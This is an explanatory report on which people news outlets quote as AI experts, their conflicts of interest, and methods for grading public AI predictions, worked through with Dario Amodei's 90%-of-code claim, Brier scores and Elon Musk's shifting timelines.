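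Another reason, according to Lüders and colleagues, is that most earlier studies that found business in control of the debate had analysed the topics of articles, not the speakers. An article can be about a company's product and still quote a sceptical scientist. The one study they cite that did analyse speakers, by Brantner and Saurwein in Austria, also did not find an industry-led debate.

The studies used different methods, so the table can't show a trend. The gap between 30% in Germany and 55% in CARMA's sample might reflect two years of growing business interest, or just the difference between a regional newspaper and an international business outlet. For readers who want to know whose AI expertise reaches the public, the German split of 41% to 20% between builders and independent scientists matters more than the even split between business and science. On that measure, Germany looks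 like the other countries. There is good evidence that company people supply most of the quotations in the United States and in CARMA's international sample, but little evidence that they do in Germany or Britain.

### Women, and people from outside the United States

*Mujeres que hablan sobre Inteligencia Artificial en la prensa digital española (2017-2021)* (Sainz de Baranda Andújar, Gai and Franco, 2026) examined four online Spanish newspapers and found that women made up 23.59% of the sources in AI news. The abstract gives the number of sources as 4,132 and the method section gives it as 5,764, so it is unclear which total the percentage is based on. The paper also found that 38% of the articles cited no source, so these counts describe only part of the coverage.

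In *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026) studied 311 articles with AI in the headline, published in El País and El Mundo from January to June 2025. Women were 26.84% of the 529 sources. The three-point rise may not reflect a real change, since the newspapers and selection rules differ. They cite the Global Media Monitoring Project's finding that women are about a quarter of the people in news of all kinds, so AI coverage looks about as male as the rest of the news.

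The group of people quoted about AI is also less male than AI research. Women held only 16% of permanent academic posts focused on AI, according to a 2021 report cited by Sainz de Baranda Andújar and colleagues, but many sources in AI stories come from politics, schools or the arts, where women are more numerous. In the Spanish articles, reporters turned to women more often on equality, education and culture, while men predominated on robotics, economics, politics and software development. The journalist's gender was also related to the source's gender, and in the 2025 sample men signed almost four times as many articles as women did.

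There is less evidence on nationality. Lüders and colleagues recorded each speaker's gender and country but report no results for either. *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026), a conference paper on five newspapers, reports a shift over time in the type, nationality and gender of the experts quoted, but its abstract gives no figures and describes the results as preliminary.

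CARMA's list of ten chief executives is a rough guide, but eight of them run American companies. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI has 1% of the attention. Hernandes and Corsi found US companies prevalent among the names in Brazil, where newspapers also relied on foreign reporting. Articles originally from the BBC World Service dominated one of the main topics, fake images and other misuse. A Brazilian reader may therefore get an article by a Brazilian journalist that quotes people chosen in London.

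### Who speaks when the story is about risk

News about the dangers of AI may quote very different people from news about AI products. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) counts 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts, of which US outlets published 7,983, or 64%, and British outlets 2,114. Forbes published the most, with 836, followed by the Guardian with 803. These figures do not show whom the outlets quoted.

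The German data offer a partial view of who is quoted when the topic is AI risk, because the open letter of March 2023 turned coverage to risk for a few weeks. Until then, most of the people newspapers quoted on chatbots had been users or people affected by them. In April 2023, performative experts, the people who build AI, rose to 35% of speakers and moral experts to 18%, while users and those affected fell to 15%. These figures come from one month and 131 speakers, and the pattern didn't last. From July to September of that year, moral experts were the largest expert group, although Lüders and colleagues found no event to explain the change.

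Predictions are even harder to isolate. The German team recorded what kind of expertise a speaker showed, but not whether the speaker was talking about the future. Vicsek and colleagues came closer by recording whether articles discussed the present or the future. Nine in ten of their articles focused on the present and only five articles dealt solely with the future, though 41% compared the two. Most of those comparisons were optimistic. Articles that quoted only invested sources were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles that quoted only people without a stake. The sample predates ChatGPT, and terms such as "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared in it, so the finding concerns optimism about products and may not apply to forecasts of human-level AI.

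## How journalists choose and label AI experts, and what interests the experts have

The story a reporter is working on strongly influences which AI experts they call. Reporters seldom start by asking who can best predict the future of AI.

### From the story to the source

A news peg is the event that makes a subject newsworthy on a given day. In AI coverage, the peg is often something a company has done. The Reuters Institute found that British outlets regularly covered the industry's promotional events, buyouts, investments and conferences, in addition to the product stories that made up much of their coverage. A launch comes with a press release and an executive to interview. When a professor concludes that AI is improving more slowly than people think, there is no such event, and a reporter may learn of it only by asking.

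The section a reporter works for also affects which experts they use. According to Dandurand and colleagues, most Canadian AI stories came from business sections, and business reporters have business contacts. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review, describes a study that compared the online accounts 33 Flemish economic journalists followed with the sources they remembered using in a single week. Business professionals made up 21% of the accounts and 37% of the sources, while experts and academics made up 9% and 17%. Both shares nearly doubled, which suggests that these reporters weren't avoiding academics, but they followed far fewer academics than business professionals.

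Press offices also supply stories. In a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 journalists, 66% said they relied on press releases, pitches and similar material for story ideas, according to PRSA's *Journalists Rely on PR Contacts for Story Ideas, Report Finds* (2026). Shrinking budgets, staff cuts and heavier workloads were the biggest obstacles for 49%. Cision, which ran the survey, sells services to press officers, and PRSA is their American trade association, so both gain if journalists seem to need press officers. But 72% of the journalists also said that fewer than a quarter of the pitches they received were relevant to their beat.

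In 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, a reporter for the technology site describes trying to get information directly from workers but always asking the company for an official statement too. This is fair to the company and gives it a voice in stories that criticise it, but reporters aren't similarly expected to quote critics in stories about a launch.

Reporters who want an independent expert usually need one the same day. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) imagines a reporter alone on a Sunday shift who has to write quickly about new dietary guidelines and calls a familiar expert. The research he summarises found that journalists look for people who are nearby, available immediately, articulate and willing to take a definite view. They also strongly favour people whom other reporters have already quoted. According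 to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Relying on Experts*, Jonathan Alter of Newsweek called such people the "usual suspects" and blamed reporters' reliance on them on deadlines and "a failure of imagination".

Journalists' preference for clear opinions matters a good deal when they cover predictions. Someone who says AI will match people at most work in 2028 is easier to quote than someone who says it will happen between 2028 and 2060.

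Reporters may also have settled on an angle before they contact an expert. Time cites the Danish political scientist Erik Albæk, who found that journalists often need an expert to legitimise a conclusion they have already reached, because the norm of objectivity stops them from stating it themselves. If the first expert doesn't support it, they can ask another. Predictions of when AGI will arrive vary so widely that a reporter can find a credentialed person to support nearly any date. A single quotation is therefore weak evidence of what most experts think.

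The German communication scholar Daniel Nölleke calls the qualities that attract reporters "expert factors". According to Lüders and colleagues, he attributes a person's value as an expert mainly to practical qualities, such as reliability, and superficial ones, such as status, prominence, attractiveness and concise speech, and mentions actual expertise only briefly. Lüders and colleagues suspect that knowledge counts for more when a technology is new and needs explaining.

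Research on the pandemic gives them some support. Melanie Leidecker-Sandmann, one of Lüders's co-authors, found that German reporters tended to choose scientists with high expertise on COVID-19, although earlier research had often found that scientific expertise correlated poorly with media appearances. But reporters can look up who has published on coronaviruses, while they have no equivalent list for the date of AGI and so have less to go on besides status and a clear way of speaking.

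### Asking the people who build it

One journalist in the Canadian study justified calling AI developers by asking who could speak about AI better than "the one who is actually making it". That reasoning is sensible for many questions. For example, someone who trains chatbots is a good person to ask why a chatbot invents references.

But Dandurand and colleagues found that AI experts in Canadian news rarely discussed the technical side of their research, because newsrooms thought it too complex for their readers. "There's only room for so much depth about technical issues," one journalist told them. The experts instead talked about what AI would become, and faced little accountability if they were wrong. So reporters chose experts for their knowledge of how the systems work but printed their predictions, which that knowledge supports much less well.

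This also helps explain why coverage of AI's future can rely on the people who build AI even when no editor intends it. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a collection of research, attributes hype partly to the cultural status of technical expertise. Readers tend to share that respect for technical skill, and newspapers reinforce it by how they label people.

 Readers tend to share that respect for technical skill, and the way newspapers label people reinforces it.

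### Labels and titles

In the New York Times articles that Barakat studied, "AI experts" meant people who worked at companies, while a professor at the University of California, Berkeley was an "outside expert". One article named its industry experts but referred to their critics only as "civil society groups and academics". Barakat takes this as a sign of whom the newspaper regards as a real expert, but she gives examples and no count. The word "outside" is also useful to readers, who learn from it that the professor doesn't work for the company. The more serious omission is that the articles had no matching label, such as "inside expert", for the people who did.

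Many of the people now called AI experts got that label fairly recently. For decades, "artificial intelligence" mainly meant symbolic AI, in which programmers try to write human reasoning into explicit rules. Today's systems come from a rival tradition, deep learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, wrote in 2022 that he had never called his own work AI and that the public and the media started doing so around 2013. Dandurand and colleagues think he overstates the media's role. Because the term's meaning has changed, a reporter who looks for an AI expert will now usually find a specialist in deep learning, who may have little sympathy for the view that deep learning will stall.

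Hinton has a grander label, the "godfather of AI", which Chinese headlines render as "AI教父". The University of Toronto, where he is an emeritus professor, titled a film about him *The Godfather in Conversation*. Its account of his press conference after he won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, *In his words*, mentions the nickname and the prize in the same sentence. The university benefits from having a famous professor, so it has a reason to repeat the nickname.

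Hinton received the physics prize for his work on Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, not for any forecast. He doesn't claim otherwise, and in the film he says he is "just sounding the alarm".

Many of these people hold several titles, and a reporter has to pick one. Dandurand and colleagues describe Bengio, Hinton, Jean-François Gagné and Joëlle Pineau as both computer scientists and technology entrepreneurs. Bengio and Gagné helped found Element AI, a Montreal company whose sale was controversial in the Canadian press. Pineau taught at McGill University while leading research at Meta. "Professor" was accurate for Bengio and Pineau, but a reader who saw only that title would have assumed they had no commercial ties.

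### What the experts stand to gain

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or reputational stake in what the audience comes to believe. The most obvious kind is equity, such as Musk's shares in xAI or academic founders' shares in their own companies.

Researchers who own no company shares still need grants. Canada has committed more than $1 billion of public money to AI, and many of its AI researchers hold or have held decision-making posts at CIFAR, a research organisation that distributes some of that money to other researchers. Dandurand and colleagues found that newspapers paid little attention to this, and that nobody they interviewed questioned the close ties between universities, industry and government.

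Campaigners benefit from media attention. Time describes a Danish study in which the press officers of 55 interest groups said that publishing surveys and reports could make them a source of expertise and win them coverage and political influence. In the same body of work, university researchers argued for a cause in over half of their appearances. Bengio fits this pattern because he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, with philanthropic money in 2025.

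Critics of the industry have financial interests too. Marcus writes books and a newsletter with paying subscribers, and people who subscribe to read that AI is overhyped may not want to hear that it isn't. Readers can see that a newsletter is for sale, but they won't know about speaking fees unless the speaker mentions them.

The researchers who study AI coverage also have interests in the subject. Dandurand and colleagues, who work in the social sciences, recommend that reporters quote more critical voices, and they planned a database of Canadian social scientists for reporters to use. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm concerned with the politics of technology, and she invites readers in her article to get in touch about diversifying the sources journalists cite. Their counts may be sound, but their interests need the same scrutiny as Musk's.

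People most easily overlook an expert's interest in their own reputation, because no money is involved. The dispute between symbolic AI and deep learning goes back to the 1950s, and people have spent whole careers on one side of it. An expert who has said for twenty years that a method cannot work, or that it will soon do everything, loses standing if that turns out to be wrong.

### Optimism, alarm and dismissal

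In figures from Vicsek and colleagues, the tone of coverage varies with the kind of source. Benefits outweighed costs in 51% of the articles that cited someone from a company and in 43% of those that cited an expert with no company tie. Among articles that cited a former company employee, benefits outweighed costs in 31% and costs dominated in 56%. Costs also dominated in seven of the eight articles that cited an activist. Many articles cited several kinds of people, so these numbers can't show that any one source changed the tone.

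Former employees are hard to judge as sources. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her over disputes about the technology, so she has both inside knowledge of how Google handled these questions and a grievance. She later founded a research institute that works on AI's present harms and benefits when public attention moves away from superintelligence. In 2022 she and Margaret Mitchell, her former co-lead, urged the press in the Washington Post to stop falling for "seemingly magical AI systems" that companies hyped. Gebru has an interest in that message, but it could still be right.

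Some critics think alarm about AI can also be promotion. Dandurand and colleagues argue that the 2023 open letter, which Bengio signed, drew attention to a distant future and away from documented harms such as worker exploitation and disinformation. They also read it as an advertisement for "responsible AI", a label that companies can adopt without accepting any binding rule. Their point about attention is reasonable, and one can check it by counting articles.

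The point about motive is much harder to check. The same article says that Bengio and his colleagues promote AI because they have invested their careers in its success. If both praising AI and calling for a halt to its development show a vested interest, then nothing Bengio said could be evidence that he was speaking against his interest. A charge of bias is useful only if it leads to a specific prediction, such as that a person's forecasts will nearly always be too early.

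### Whether a stake should disqualify a speaker

Defenders of quoting insiders reply that people get their knowledge from the same job that gives them a stake. The people who train the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them, and a newspaper that refused to quote anyone with an interest would exclude most people who have seen the newest systems, as well as many professors. Lüders and colleagues cite research finding that most people who write about AI know too little about the technology to manage without experts' help.

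This is a good argument for quoting insiders, but a weaker one for quoting them alone or without mentioning their stake. It works best for claims that draw on inside knowledge, such as an engineer's account of how a model was tested, which another engineer can often check. Claims about the state of the world in 2030 draw on that knowledge much less, can't be checked yet, and may be the ones investors care about most. The Canadian evidence suggests that newspapers mainly printed claims of this second kind.

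### Rules on fake experts and on disclosure

The most visible changes in newsroom practice in 2025 and 2026 addressed a more basic problem, whether the quoted expert exists. In January 2026, *Named* (Waugh, 2026) listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared more than 1,000 times in the British press. A month later, for *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) checked 250 articles that quoted "experts" in five British newspapers. In 24 cases the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was not named. The true rate across the press is probably lower, because Waugh and Ponsford chose newspapers that had published fakes before.

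Most of these articles began with press officers who wanted mentions of a brand and links to its website. One travel company admitted that its much-quoted travel writer was not a real person, and described her as a "representative voice" for its staff. Alex Cassidy, whose agency helped with the research, blamed deadlines that discourage journalists from checking, so that "the fastest PR wins". The fake experts Waugh and Ponsford describe commented on travel, perfume and home improvement, not AI, but the same time pressure leads AI reporters to quote familiar names.

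Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, responded with stricter policies and a directory of trusted PR agencies, and said it was considering blocking all email from some other agencies. Its content chief, David Higgerson, admitted that agencies it had previously trusted had sent it fake quotes. Other publishers have been reviewing their use of the online services reporters use to ask for expert comment, according to Press Gazette's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*.

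Journalists can also publish invented quotations from real experts. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes how a European journalist apologised for using AI to fabricate quotations, including some attributed to the piece's author. A directory of agencies would not catch this, so someone would have to ask the expert.

Checking that an expert exists and said the quoted words does not reveal the expert's financial interests. In the journalism handbook *Identifying Appropriate Sources*, Zamith warns about intersecting interests, such as substantial stock in a company. Trusting News, in *Diversify who you frame as an ‘expert’*, asks journalists to consider a source's motivations and independence. Disclosing a financial interest can take very little space, as Morris showed with Musk's fundraising for xAI and Tangen shows with his fund's holdings. It would be harder to explain as briefly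 that a professor has defended the same theory since the 1990s.

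## How a public prediction can be scored

Knowing what an expert stands to gain gives readers a reason to check the expert's predictions, but it doesn't show whether they were accurate. To score a prediction, a scorer records its exact wording and date, writes a rule for what would make it true, finds out what happened, and grades the prediction against the rule. The scorer then does the same for all the expert's other predictions, because one hit or miss is weak evidence of how accurate the expert is.

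In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would soon write 90% of code. Scorekeepers have since marked the prediction as a failure, but Amodei has called it "absolutely true".

### Fixing the words and the date

At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the council's president asked Amodei on 10 March 2025 how AI would affect jobs. Amodei said that in programming "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program was for, how to design it and whether it was secure (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

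Reporters made Amodei's prediction sound firmer than it was. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI would be writing "90% of all the code produced" within three to six months, which adds "all" and drops "I think". Entrepreneur reported that AI "will write all code for software engineers within a year", although the same article quotes Amodei saying "may". Someone who graded him on that sentence would mark him wrong for a claim he hedged.

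Amodei gave no probability for the 90% claim. That evening he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in a different prediction, that within two to four years AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. A scorer can check only one statement, that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" by 10 September 2025 at the latest.

### Setting the rule

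The rule has to specify whose code counts. Amodei was answering a question about jobs in general, and went on to say that AI would eventually do everything people do in every industry. That suggests he meant all code. But he introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which sounds like a report from inside his own company. A column in The Information, published just after the six months ran out, took him to mean all code, and that is the more natural reading.

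Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* takes the narrower reading and calls it charitable. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, published the post a little over seven months after the remark. By then Amodei had adopted the narrow reading himself, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Speakers can always narrow a claim after its deadline, so scorers should choose the reading before they look at the outcome.

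The rule also needs a definition of what counts as code. Redwood Research counted lines that people or AI merge into a shared codebase that colleagues use or that runs in a product. It left out scripts that someone runs once and throws away, and code that AI generates as training material for other AI. It counted work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, as long as it was the kind of thing an employee might do.

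### Finding the outcome

The nearest figures for all code are in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. Neither figure is for September 2025 exactly, but both are far below 90%.

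The broad reading may have come true later. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, programmers and AI tools made about a billion commits, or saved changes, on GitHub in all of 2025, and about 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people alone were now making as many commits as people and AI tools together made in 2025, they would account for about 7% of the mid-2026 total. This inference is crude because commits vary in size, the count doesn't show who wrote them, and plenty of code never reaches GitHub. It suggests that the claim was early but doesn't establish that it was true.

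The evidence is better for Anthropic alone. Redwood Research estimated in its post, partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. Including throwaway scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though hard to measure. In January 2026 the engineer who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson told Nolan that it was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic reports that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its merged code by May 2026.

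The company then disclosed, before its stock market listing, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) attributes the figure to an amended filing of 2 November. But LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gave the figure on 27 October, the day after the date on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it was probably in the original filing. LeMagIT's headline also mislabels Anthropic's code as Claude's, so reports of outcomes need to be checked as carefully as reports of predictions.

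### Grading it

| What "the code" means | Share around the deadline, September 2025 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code | Roughly 30% on the nearest figures | No direct count | Miss |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% of contributions in September 2026 | Miss, then true about a year late |
| Anthropic's code including throwaway scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimates | Unclear, possibly a hit |
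| Code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | About 90% for Claude Code in January 2026 | Hit |

When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams", which is the reading in the bottom row. His audience in March 2025 would not have understood him that way. His prediction was badly wrong on the natural reading and off by about a year on the charitable one.

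His error still looks smaller than that of anyone who expected little change. Before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code, so he was predicting an enormous jump, which did happen.

Under the narrow reading, a correct prediction is weaker evidence of foresight, because a chief executive can influence how his own staff write code. Redwood Research points out in a post that employees may use AI as much as possible partly to learn how to use it and to test their own product. The post's writer had predicted that Amodei would be wrong, and so also had a stake in the grade.

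Even if the prediction had come true, it would not have told the Council's audience what they wanted to know, which was what would happen to jobs. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of code would less than double engineers' output, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. According to TecStudio, Anthropic's filing reports that daily code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level, with the caution that this measures volume, not productivity.

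### Scoring stated probabilities

Scoring predictions only as right or wrong treats a speaker who was certain the same as one who thought the event slightly more likely than not. The Brier score accounts for their confidence. It is the average, over all predictions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

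Suppose a confident forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and a cautious one gives each a 60% chance. If an event happens, the confident forecaster's penalty is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and the cautious one's is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If it doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, respectively.

If nine of the ten events happen, the confident forecaster averages (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09 and the cautious one 0.18. If only six happen, the confident forecaster averages (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time, and the cautious one averages 0.24. The confident forecaster scores better than the cautious one only if more than three-quarters of the events happen.

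The example also shows calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When six events out of ten happen, the cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the confident one is overconfident. When nine happen, the confident forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the cautious one is underconfident. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

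Public remarks rarely include probabilities, so scorers have to supply them. Redwood Research treats Amodei's "three to six months" as a range around a best guess of four and a half months, and infers that he thought AI was about 65% likely to be writing 90% of code within six. On the narrow reading, under which the prediction failed, the squared-error penalty is 0.65², or about 0.42. Amodei stated no probability himself, and if the scorer instead takes "I think we'll be there" to mean 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.81, nearly twice as large.

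Redwood Research's analysis also measures the miss in bits, and its author estimates that he would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit. A one-bit lead means giving the actual outcome twice as much probability as the other forecaster did. For example, a rival who was 80% sure that the share would still be under 90% after six months gave the true outcome 2.3 times the 35% implied for Amodei, a lead of about 1.2 bits. That is about as much evidence about who is the better forecaster as a single heads gives you that a coin has two heads.

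### Predictions that come true late

The simplest way to score a prediction that comes true late is to mark it wrong. This is harsh, but it stops speakers from claiming credit however late the event happens. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a later interview that AI had progressed about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable over a decade, but if it were applied to a six-month prediction, nobody could mark him wrong for two and a half years.

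Partial credit is a compromise, but the amount is arbitrary. Todd's rule of thumb is that when a company leader says six months, it means six to 18 months. That would barely excuse Amodei on the narrow reading, since September 2026 was 18 months after he spoke.

A better method is to ask for probabilities at several dates and score each one. The event in the table below is AI writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code, assumed to have happened by month 18 but not by month 12. All the probabilities except Redwood's 65% are invented.

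| | By month 6 | By month 12 | By month 18 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | No | No | Yes | |
| Optimist | 65% | 90% | 97% | 0.41 |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Sceptic | 2% | 5% | 10% | 0.27 |

The moderate wins on average, but a scorer who checks only month 6 would pick the sceptic, and one who checks only month 18 would pick the optimist. Anyone who chooses the checking date after the fact can therefore choose the winner. The same problem applies to predictions that something will not happen, so a sceptic's prediction that was right in September 2025 needs checking again a year later.

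### Why one outcome cannot grade "a 10% chance of catastrophe"

Suppose one scientist gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by some date, a critic gives 1%, and the date passes without a catastrophe. The scientist's Brier score is 0.01 and the critic's is 0.0001, and the lower score is better. But the critic would have scored better nine times out of ten even if the true probability had been 10%.

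The critic gave a quiet outcome a 99% chance and the scientist gave it 90%, so a quiet outcome would favour the critic by a factor of 1.1. It would take about 25 separate forecasts like this, all ending quietly, for the evidence to favour the critic by ten to one. This forecast covers the next few decades and can be scored only once.

If the catastrophe did happen, it would favour the scientist by ten to one and refute any flat claim that it was impossible, though there might be nobody left to score the predictions. In the meantime, scorers can grade the same person's smaller, dated predictions, such as when AI will be able to do a particular dangerous task. A good record on those would be some reason to take the larger estimate seriously.

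### Counting every prediction

Amodei made several other predictions at the Council that evening. He said that AI able to walk an unskilled person through making biological or similar weapons might arrive that year. He also said that AI would eventually do everything humans can, but gave no date. Scoring only the 90% remark, the one people remember, could make his record look worse than it is, since people remember some predictions because they failed.

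One online archive lists 34 predictions about AI, starting with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's claim in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Twenty of the 34 predictions are closed, and the archive explains why each of the 20 was wrong. This success rate of zero reflects how the archive picks its entries, since a collection of failures would have the same rate even if the people in it had been right about nearly everything else.

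AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is more careful. It publishes its grading rule and dated evidence for its verdicts, and it counts successes as well as misses. In September 2026 it listed 11 forecasts and had graded five. The forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was a hit. The other four, including Amodei's 90% forecast, were misses.

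One correct prediction out of five is weak evidence of poor accuracy because the sample is so small. Someone who is right half the time would get one or none out of five about 19% of the time. The site also aims to log the "loudest" predictions, and it counts only those that are settled. Predictions with short deadlines settle first, so people who said "next year" already have a score, while a forecast that human-level AI is a decade away is still pending.

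A verdict can also depend on the scoring rule. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. The AI Forecast Ledger tests this by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and the number of radiologists grew. That is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than radiologists do. Two AI models independently agreed with the verdict, which helps only if the rule was right.

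The State of AI Report has the best of these public records. It is an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following year's edition grades all of them without changing their wording. By its own count, the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a score of 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit earns half a point.

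Partial hits affect the score more in some years than others. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so they score 20% if partial hits count as misses and 45% if each counts as half a hit. A partial hit is a prediction that got the direction right but a condition wrong, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The authors decide for themselves which predictions are partial hits, and they advise readers to treat these "with appropriate suspicion".

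Most of the misses were wrong about timing. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report marked that prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

It is hard to say whether 48% is good. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because they choose unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing within a year, and could score far higher by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. That is a fair defence, but they don't attach probabilities to their predictions, so readers can't tell how confident they were. They are well calibrated if they thought each prediction was about 50% likely, but badly overconfident if they thought each was 90% likely.

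### Why two honest scorecards can disagree

All four misses on the AI Forecast Ledger were predictions whose dates were too early, which looks like evidence of hype. Epoch AI and Todd scored forecasts collected from whole groups and found that people had mostly underestimated AI, which can also be true.

The same set of predictions can support opposite conclusions, depending on which ones are scored. Suppose 100 researchers each name the year in which AI will pass some test. Their median guess is 2033, and five of them say 2026 or earlier. AI passes in 2029. Someone who scores the whole panel finds that the median guess was four years too late and concludes that experts underestimate AI. But reporters quoted the five, because earlier dates make better stories, and someone who scores the quotations finds that every one was too early and concludes that experts hype AI.

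Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of scorecard also tend to cover different things. Panels often forecast AI's test results, which have improved quickly. Three of the Ledger's four misses were about work (radiology, programming and AI agents joining the workforce), where change depends on employers, regulators and habits as well as on the technology. To find out how much of the gap is due to selection, a scorer would have to ask executives and a panel the same questions on the same day and grade every answer, including the dull ones.

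## Predictions by company leaders

Nobody has asked executives and a panel the same questions on the same day, so the executives' records must be pieced together from interviews, essays and posts. Musk, Altman and Amodei received three-quarters of the attention in CARMA's ranking of chief executives, and the AI Forecast Ledger lists at least one forecast by each of them as a miss. Hassabis gets less attention, but he and his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg have also given dates for AGI, and Legg's has barely changed since 2009.

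### Musk on superhuman AI

In 2017 Musk commented on a study that predicted AI would outperform people at everything by 2060. He thought it would happen sooner, around 2030 to 2040, according to Mehta. He later moved his date to 2029, and then, in the April 2024 interview with Tangen, to the end of 2025. He repeated that prediction a month later, answering "Next year" when a Google product manager asked on X how long it would be until AGI, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

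| When Musk said it | What AI would do | Deadline | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform people at everything | 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 20 months |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026 | 11 months |
| 31 August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, "or maybe 2028, at the latest" | 15 to 27 months |

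The 2025 prediction was wrong. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*. He wouldn't have said this if he thought such AI already existed. By late summer he had moved the date to the end of 2027.

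Musk's deadline moved back by 24 months in the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026. He hedged again in Davos but not in August. About two weeks before the August post, he told the editor of *The Economist* that he was very good at predicting the future, according to *Las predicciones de Elon Musk, el moderno «Casandra», para el futuro cercano* (Alvy, 2026).

Press reports can make it hard to see that a predicted date has moved later. Mehta's article on the September post opens with the claim that Musk had "once again brought forward his timeline". Musk's new date was earlier than that of the AI researcher François Chollet, whose forecast of a 10-to-20-year change in science he was answering, but it was one to two years later than the date Musk himself had given in Davos eight months before.

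Musk deserves some credit for the direction of his prediction. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, so "smarter than any one human" has become a defensible description in that field, about a year late, though he didn't limit his prediction to mathematics.

### Musk on driverless cars

Musk's dates for driverless cars are easier to check because people can see whether the cars are on the road, and he missed all three of the dates given here. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In 2016 he aimed for a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In January 2021 he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year.

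Musk made his most specific forecast at an investor event in April 2019, when he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Tesla planned to let owners add their cars to a ride-sharing app. Musk said they could earn $30,000 a year while Tesla took 25% to 30% of the revenue. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* noted that he gave few supporting details. Anticipating the objection that he misses deadlines, Musk said, "Sometimes I am not on time. But I get it done".

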